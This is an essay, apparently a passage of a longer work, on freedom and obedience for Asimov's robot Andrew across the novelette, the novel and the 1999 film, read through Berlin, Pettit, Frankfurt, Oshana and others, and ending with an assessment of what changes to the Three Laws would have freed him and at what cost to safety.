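*The Positronic Man*, Asimov and Silverberg's novel, expands Andrew's conversation with the robot surgeon and has him speak about obedience much more forcefully than he does in the novelette. Andrew tells the surgeon that it must take orders from any human, "a child, a fool, a boor, a rogue", and that he could order it to take itself apart limb by limb. The surgeon replies that it would carry out degrading orders, but that "they would not seem idiotic or trivial or degrading to me." Andrew's anger in the novel sounds like that of someone who remembers such orders,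 and it makes it easier to see that, although both robots have to obey, only Andrew finds it humiliating.

The surgeon also contrasts the Hippocratic Oath, which is "a voluntary pledge", with its own duty not to do harm, which is innate in its circuits. The same contrast applies to the Second Law. A Roman freedman swore an oath to work for his patron and could break it, whereas Andrew never swore anything.

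Silverberg deals with race directly at one point, when Andrew chooses the skin of his android body. He picks a blend of human colours so that nobody can tell at a glance which race he belongs to, "since in fact he belonged to none". This makes him less representative of Black Americans, who could never choose a colour that kept them out of the question of race.

### The 1999 film

Chris Columbus's film, with Robin Williams as Andrew, changes much more. Silverberg told Liptak that about half of the script was a faithful adaptation of his expansion. Most of the scenes that concern freedom and obedience are in the other half.

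| | Novelette (1976) | Novel (1992) | Film (1999) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who frees Andrew? | A regional court | A court | Sir, without a court |
| Does the attack on the road remain? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who abuses his obedience? | Strangers, after he is free | Strangers, after he is free | Sir's elder daughter, while the family owns him |
| Do the Laws still bind him once he is free? | Yes | Yes | Nobody repeals them, but they hardly affect him |

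In the film, Sir refuses Andrew's money, frees him at once and tells him to leave the house. "You wanted freedom," he says. "You must accept the consequences." Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek attributes Sir's anger to the shock of recognizing himself as a slave owner. Ellis compares Andrew with the African Americans who had nowhere to go when planters evicted them after the Civil War, but he finds the comparison weak because Andrew, who has money and builds himself a house by the sea, copes so easily.

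Owners in the United States often freed people privately, so the film is closer to history here than the novelette. But a private act can't establish a rule. Sir frees Andrew out of hurt, and no judge has to explain why a robot might be entitled to freedom or decide whether another robot could have it. Because no court is involved in freeing him, the film also loses the contrast between what a court can and can't do.

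Columbus drops the attack but keeps one cruel use of the Second Law. Grace, the elder daughter, orders Andrew to jump from an upstairs window soon after he arrives. Sir responds by telling his children that Andrew is valuable property and that they must treat him as courteously as a member of the family. In the novelette, strangers give Andrew the worst orders long after the ruling, whereas in the film the worst order comes from a family member, and a kind owner stops it from happening again. A viewer could easily conclude that Andrew's obedience was a problem of being owned, and that it ended when he left.

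Nothing later in the film corrects this impression. Andrew falls in love with Little Miss's granddaughter Portia, kisses her too forcefully and sabotages her wedding to another man. The Andrew of the novelette, who needed a full minute to approve of embarrassing a company president, would probably have been unable to do this.

In the film, Andrew also travels the country looking for robots like himself and finds only broken machines and menial workers, none of them self-aware. The one lively exception, Galatea, turns out to have a factory-made personality chip. This makes it easier to accept that Andrew alone should be free, since the other robots apparently don't want freedom. It also weakens the film's parallel with American slavery, because the people who remained enslaved wanted freedom as much as those who escaped.

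Both reviewers object to the casting. Ellis counts only two prominent characters of colour, a jazz singer and the President who finally grants Andrew's petition. Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek notes that even the robots end up with white skin, and wonders whether this was deliberate. The choice is odd in a film that borrows so much from Black history.

Ellis thinks the film succeeds in one respect, because Andrew wants the law to recognize his marriage. Ellis connects this with *Loving v. Virginia* (1967), in which the Supreme Court struck down bans on interracial marriage, and with the campaign for same-sex marriage that was growing when the film appeared. Mississippi's Black Code is part of the same history, as it made marriage between a Black and a white person punishable by life in prison. The marriage plot gives Andrew a right that a legislature really can grant, but it also turns the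 film's last legal struggle away from the orders a robot must obey.

Those orders return briefly at the end. Andrew has just died, and Portia asks Galatea, now their nurse, to disconnect her life support. Galatea resists until Portia makes it an order. Ellis calls this a gross violation of the First Law, and by Asimov's ranking of the laws it is. Galatea still obeys orders even though the President has just recognized Andrew as a man.

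## Whether Andrew was free

After the ruling, Sir gives Andrew one last order, to do as he pleases. Andrew can hardly disobey it, since doing anything he wants satisfies it. But Sir is still exercising his power over Andrew, however generously, and he could withdraw the order the next morning.

Little Miss points out that the Three Laws still hold, and Sir asks how Andrew can then be free. Andrew replies, "Are not human beings bound by their laws, Sir?" Sir says he isn't going to argue and leaves the room. Andrew often defends himself by pointing out that people do the same. When George tells him it is a shame to cover such a functional body with trousers, Andrew answers that human bodies are functional too and people cover them anyway. George at least gives some reasons why the cases differ, while Sir gives none, though there are good ones.

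The law imposes duties on people and penalties for breaking them, but people can still decide whether to obey. A driver in a hurry can break the speed limit and pay the fine, and a man who thinks a war is wrong can refuse to fight and go to prison. Andrew cannot refuse an order he thinks is wicked or silly and accept the consequences.

The Second Law also differs from human laws in what it requires. A speed limit is set in advance for everyone on the road, but what the Second Law requires of Andrew depends on what people order him to do. A comparable human statute would make certain people obey any passer-by. Nobody would call those people free just because everyone lives under laws of some kind.

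Even if human laws are comparable to the Three Laws, Andrew's reply may not help him. In a conversation with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, the philosopher Philip Pettit mentions Jeremy Bentham's view that law makes people unfree because it constrains them (Mounk and Pettit, in *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*). If Bentham was right, Andrew's reply shows only that humans are less free than they might be.

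### What people can't help

Andrew would have done better to compare himself with people who cannot help what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* uses the example of a smoker driving across town to buy cigarettes. Nobody forces her to go, but she is failing to control a passion she would rather be rid of. People without addictions also have dispositions they never chose. A man whose parents taught him to hate cruelty may find that he can't bring himself to drown a kitten, and few people would think him less free for that. Andrew could say that his brain's design shaped him as upbringing shaped that man.

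This defence works well for the First Law but poorly for the Second. Andrew can't hurt the two men on the road, but he shows no sign of wanting to, and many decent people would feel the same. The man who can't drown a kitten acts on his own horror, whereas Andrew undresses because a stranger tells him to. Even the smoker's craving is her own, and a passer-by can't give her a new one just by speaking. The nearest human case would be a man whom a hypnotist had left so suggestible that he did whatever anybody said, and his friends would think he needed treatment.

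### Interference and permission

Whether Andrew is free also depends on what freedom is. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, first given as a lecture in 1958, Berlin (1969) called freedom from interference "negative" liberty. A person has it to the degree that others leave her free to act, whoever is in charge. Berlin therefore accepts that a liberal-minded despot could allow his subjects a great deal of liberty. Sir is like such a despot within his household. If Little Miss is right that the family had given Andrew no unwelcome order for twenty years, he had most of his negative liberty while he was still property. The one reason for doubt is that the family themselves judged which orders he would have minded.

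Berlin also says that inability is not a lack of political liberty. A man isn't coerced just because he can't jump more than ten feet in the air, or can't read because he is blind. Coercion requires other people to interfere deliberately where he could otherwise have acted. U.S. Robots could use this to argue that the Second Law takes no liberty from Andrew, because he has never been able to disobey.

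That argument is open to doubt even on Berlin's terms. He allows that a poor man may consider his poverty coercion if he believes that other people's arrangements caused it, and engineers certainly arranged Andrew's obedience. In any case, the argument doesn't apply to the men on the road. Andrew could keep his clothes on until the tall one ordered him to take them off. The man interfered deliberately, although he used only his voice.

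In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) defends an older idea of freedom, which he traces to the Roman republic. On this view, one person dominates another's choice if he can interfere in it more or less at will, whether or not he does. Interfering includes removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it or credibly threatening to do any of these. Pettit's example is an employer who could fire a worker for her political opinions but lets her speak as she likes. Pettit says she has latitude but not liberty, because she speaks with the employer's permission.

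In the conversation with Mounk, Pettit describes the Romans' example of a slave whose master is so kind and gullible that the slave can easily outwit him. The slave does almost everything he wants but is still unfree, because he remains subject to his master's will. Pettit finds the same complaint among the American colonists, who objected when the British Parliament, while repealing the Stamp Act, declared that it had the right to impose such taxes whenever it wished. Sir likewise stops using a power that he still has.

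Sir couldn't have given up all his power over Andrew even if he had tried. Mounk brings up John Stuart Mill, who wanted to renounce the rights English law gave him over his wife but had no way to do so. A legislature could change the law of marriage, and a court did end Sir's ownership of Andrew, but neither could change how Andrew's brain responded to Sir's orders.

For most people, an order without a threat behind it isn't interference in Pettit's sense. George could refuse if a stranger told him to stand on his head, but the same order would leave Andrew no option except to obey. On Pettit's view, then, Andrew no longer had an owner after the court freed him, but everyone who could command him before still can.

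Pettit's paper is partly a reply to Niko Kolodny, who thinks subordination, or being ranked below another person, is a more serious wrong than domination. As Pettit reads Kolodny, a stronger person could presumably end a weaker person's subordination by refusing to use or endorse his own power over them, but this couldn't end the domination. Sir makes a fair attempt at such a refusal when he tells Andrew to do as he pleases, though he says it in a bad temper. But subordination can also continue because the weaker person submits, as Andrew may be doing when he goes on calling him Sir.

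### Looking people in the eye

Pettit holds that freedom requires adequate security against interference, but not perfect security. Any pedestrian could push another under a bus, so nobody would be free if the security had to be perfect. People have enough when each can look the others in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere. Laws usually provide this security, and sometimes social norms are enough.

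Andrew gets a chance to take this test literally while he waits at Paul's law firm, some years after the attack. People come into the room to stare at him, and he looks at each of them calmly, "and each in turn looked away." But Pettit notes that a person can be too brave to show fear and still be unfree. The test is whether the person has good reason to be afraid. Andrew does, since any of those visitors could have told him to stand on his head, and Paul has already explained that the law against harmful orders is mostly unenforceable.

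Pettit says that a person who doesn't know he has the means to interfere isn't really able to interfere, and so doesn't dominate anyone. Andrew's body looks human, and most of the readers who sit near him in the library take him for a man, so by this reasoning they don't dominate him. Any of them could gain that power, though, by overhearing a remark about who he is.

The people who do know are mostly well-mannered friends and colleagues, and Pettit allows that norms can sometimes provide enough security. But Andrew's secrecy about his last operation suggests that he doesn't trust manners to protect him when it matters. Officials are a separate danger, since Andrew believes one could have him dismantled without a trial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination notes that Roman republicans had different words for domination by the state and by private people, and Andrew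 remains exposed to both.

### Addicts and orders

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) is more interested in how people regard their own desires. People want things, but they also want some of their desires, and not others, to move them to act. Frankfurt calls this second kind of want a second-order volition, and thinks that only beings who have second-order volitions are persons. A "wanton", in his terms, is a creature that doesn't care which of its desires it acts on.

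Frankfurt imagines two drug addicts who always give in to their cravings. One hates his addiction and struggles against it. When he takes the drug, he can truly say that a force other than his own has moved him. The other is a wanton, who never considers whether he wants this craving to move him. Frankfurt also discusses a willing addict who, according to the summary *Frankfurt's Theory*, is glad of his craving and would do whatever was necessary to get it back if he lost it.

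As he lay on the ground, Andrew would have liked to signal to George, but the order to lie there kept him still. This conflict alone does not make him like the unwilling addict, since a wanton can also have conflicting desires. Andrew must also want the Second Law not to move him, and Asimov never quite says that he does. The best evidence comes near the end of Andrew's life, when he asks the robot surgeon whether it is offended that he can give it orders. He would hardly ask unless he had found the idea offensive himself.

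The unwilling addict seems a better comparison for Andrew than a prisoner in chains. Frankfurt thinks a person can lose the freedom to act without losing the freedom of his will, and a chained prisoner can still form whatever intentions he likes. If the order were like a chain, the men would have taken away only Andrew's freedom of action. But the Second Law operates in the brain that decides, rather than on the limbs.

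Frankfurt's account gives the more awkward result that Andrew is already close to free during his quiet years with the Martins, before he offers everything he has for legal freedom. Frankfurt says that somebody who can do what he wants, and can also have the will he wants, has "all the freedom it is possible to desire or to conceive." Andrew carves because he wants to, he enjoys it, and he shows no wish to be rid of the desire.

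Frankfurt can partly explain why. He says that a person feels the lack of a free will when he knows that his will matches his wishes only by "a happy chance", and not by his own doing. Andrew's will matches his wishes because the Martins happen to be kind. However, Frankfurt was not writing about masters, and a human slave could have complete control of his own will. Andrew is unusual because other people's power over him works through his will. As long as anyone can command him, no court can fully give him the freedom Frankfurt describes.

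### Oshana and Hill

Marina Oshana thinks a person's desires alone can't show whether she is autonomous. In *Personal Autonomy and Society* (1998), she considers a contented slave who chose slavery and still approves of the choice. There may be nothing wrong with his mind, but he is not autonomous because somebody else decides how he lives. Oshana holds that autonomy also requires a reasonable range of options and suitable relations with other people. A person needs protection from assault and from attempts to take away her civil and economic rights. She must also be able to pursue aims that people with authority over her don't share, without suffering serious reprisals. Bales assumes a view of this kind in his argument about designed servants, and quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that autonomy is "in part a social ideal".

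On Oshana's view, the freedom ruling benefits Andrew even though it doesn't change his brain. He can choose his own jobs, and nobody can sell him for choosing badly. But he still has no effective protection from assault when he meets the men on the road. By the time he works on the Moon, he has money, a law firm and a profession in which people respect him. He meets far more of Oshana's conditions than he did as a butler, but he is hardly secure, because an official can dismantle him.

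Thomas Hill's *Servility and Self-Respect* (1973) is about servility, a failing easily confused with a lack of freedom. Hill's deferential wife is servile because she fails to understand her own moral rights or to give them their proper importance, not simply because she does what her husband wants. Somebody who knows his rights and gives way only because he has no choice isn't servile in this sense. Andrew may have been a little servile when he waited years to ask for his freedom to spare Sir's feelings. On the road he is not servile at all, although he obeys every order he can.

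Andrew lacks the resentment that usually goes with self-respect. Not everyone accepts that he is free, and Asimov writes that he was "incapable of resenting that". In *Freedom and Resentment*, the philosopher P. F. Strawson argued that demanding goodwill from people is the same thing as being prone to disapproval and indignation when they disregard the demand. If so, somebody else has to make the demand for Andrew, and Little Miss does, hearing about the attack "in a fury of indignation" while Andrew studies the legal arguments. But he later demands a new body and recognition as a man without much sign of anger, so perhaps Strawson's claim is truer of human beings than of robots.

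### Four moments in Andrew's life

The table applies the four accounts of freedom to Andrew. It leaves out Hill's idea because a person can be unfree without being servile.

| What freedom requires | With the family, after twenty years without an unwelcome order | Just after the ruling | During the attack | Late in life, looking human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interference (Berlin) | Largely free: the family lets him do as he likes | Largely free: his daily life changes little | Unfree: the men's orders stop him from acting as he wishes | Largely free: hardly anyone tries to command him |
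| No domination (Pettit) | Unfree: he acts with Sir's permission, and anybody can command him | Unfree: he has no owner, but anybody can still command him | Unfree: the men have unchecked power over him and use it | Partly free: most strangers don't know their power, but some people do |
| Acting on desires he endorses (Frankfurt) | Free in his daily work, but only while nobody gives him an order he would hate | The same: the ruling doesn't change his will | Unfree: an order moves him against his wishes | Mostly free: he acts on wishes he has held for decades, but an order could still override them |
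| Suitable social conditions (Oshana) | Not autonomous: Sir could sell him or keep his money | Closer: he chooses his work, but has little protection | Not autonomous: he depends on George's arrival | Closer still: he has money, lawyers and standing, but officials could dismantle him |

Andrew is unfree during the attack under all four accounts. They differ most over his years with the family, because Berlin counts what people do to Andrew, while Pettit also counts what they could do to him. Berlin's defenders can say that Andrew was free until the men interfered with him, and that it is odd to call him a victim of orders nobody gave.

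Pettit has the better case here. Even before the attack, anyone who knew what Andrew was could use a few words to stop him from resisting, fleeing or calling for help. Humans also risk meeting violent strangers, but they can resist or call for help. Andrew also had to arrange his life around other people's power even when nobody was using it, as his long delay in asking for his freedom shows.

### What would have made him free

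The risk of freeing a robot from obedience depends on how much the Second Law adds to safety. The First Law already stops a robot from doing anything that it knows will injure someone. The Second Law helps when a person sees a danger that the robot has missed. If a robot is about to start a machine and hasn't noticed the mechanic inside, a shout of "Stop!" will stop it before anyone has time to explain why. But an order can't stop a robot that wrongly believes it is saving a life, because the First Law outranks the Second.

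Andrew probably had a legal right to refuse orders after the ruling, but it would have done little for him without the ability to refuse. If robots could refuse every order, people could no longer count on stopping one in an emergency by shouting at it. A designer could keep that safeguard by letting robots refuse anything except an order to stop. The exception would need a limit, since otherwise two men could order Andrew to stop and keep him standing in the road while they fetched tools to take him apart. A robot might have to stop at once but be free to move again after a few seconds if nobody gave it a reason to stay still. This would preserve most of the safety, and the main loss would be convenience, because robots could also refuse household chores.

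Another remedy would be to limit who may command him. If Andrew had to obey only the Martins, he could have ignored the two men and walked on. This might make robots safer in some ways, since a stranger couldn't order one to smash a shop window. But a stranger who saw the mechanic in the machine also couldn't order the robot to stop, and the robot would have to recognize the right people reliably. Letting the robot judge for itself who deserves obedience, as the robots do in Asimov's "...That Thou Art Mindful of Him", would be worse still.

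Such a limit would also leave Andrew with a few kind masters, which on Pettit's view is roughly the position he tried to buy his way out of, unless the list named only Andrew himself. Berlin says Kant identified freedom with obedience to "a law which we prescribe to ourselves", and a robot that took orders only from itself would come close to that. However, its makers would have to rewrite the Second Law, which covers only orders from human beings.

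Removing the Second Law would free Andrew from everyone's orders, if anyone could do it without turning him into a different robot. The First Law would still make him stop once somebody told him about the mechanic, but he might ignore a shouted order that gave no reason. If robots throughout society lacked the Second Law, the greater danger would be damage that they didn't count as injury to a human being, such as cutting down a forest while people begged them not to. In a region with nearly as many robots as people, that would be a serious loss of control. Removing the law from Andrew alone seems to carry little risk, though his good behaviour is weak evidence of this because he had the Second Law all along.

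Letting a robot refuse orders except in emergencies seems to give it the most freedom for the least danger. But a robot that has to stop when a stranger shouts is still less free than one that doesn't, even if the rule is wise, and Berlin warns against calling a loss of liberty a gain because it serves some other good. The robot would also need laws against violence, because two strong men who caught Andrew could still take him apart by hand as long as the First Law kept him from fighting back.

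### A form of words

None of these remedies was available to Andrew. Little Miss, trying to persuade her angry father that he would lose nothing, told him that Andrew wanted only "a form of words". By Berlin's measure, she was nearly right about the first day after the ruling, which seemed to change little because the Martins were kind. But without the ruling, Sir could have left Andrew to somebody in his will, and Andrew could not be sure that every later owner would be kind.

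Andrew had told the judge that, if freed, he might do no more than before, but with greater joy. He never says afterwards that he is happier. The best evidence that he is happier is the surge in his electrical potential when he decides to visit the library, a decision Asimov calls "triumphant." Andrew had once explained his enjoyment of carving by its effect on his circuits, so the surge may well be joy.

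Andrew's joy doesn't prove that he is freer, since the robot surgeon takes pleasure in obeying. Berlin insists that liberty and human happiness are different things. He adds that people who ask for liberty often want recognition, which he thinks is a different good. This fits Andrew quite well, since Little Miss says that he "wants to be called free", and he later spends decades trying to be called a man. But the recognition also affects what he does. Once the court has called him free, he begins to act as he thinks a free robot should, for instance by not asking George for books.

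Andrew's work also changes after the ruling. His carving and furniture making both began with orders, but he now takes up projects that no human has suggested. He decides to write a history of robots, and later to found a science of android bodies, because, he tells Paul, he lives too long for one career to seize him "by the throat". A fond owner might have allowed all this, but Andrew no longer needs an owner's permission. He would still have had to obey if George had told him to drop the history, but when Andrew first describes it, George raises his eyebrows and says nothing directly about it.
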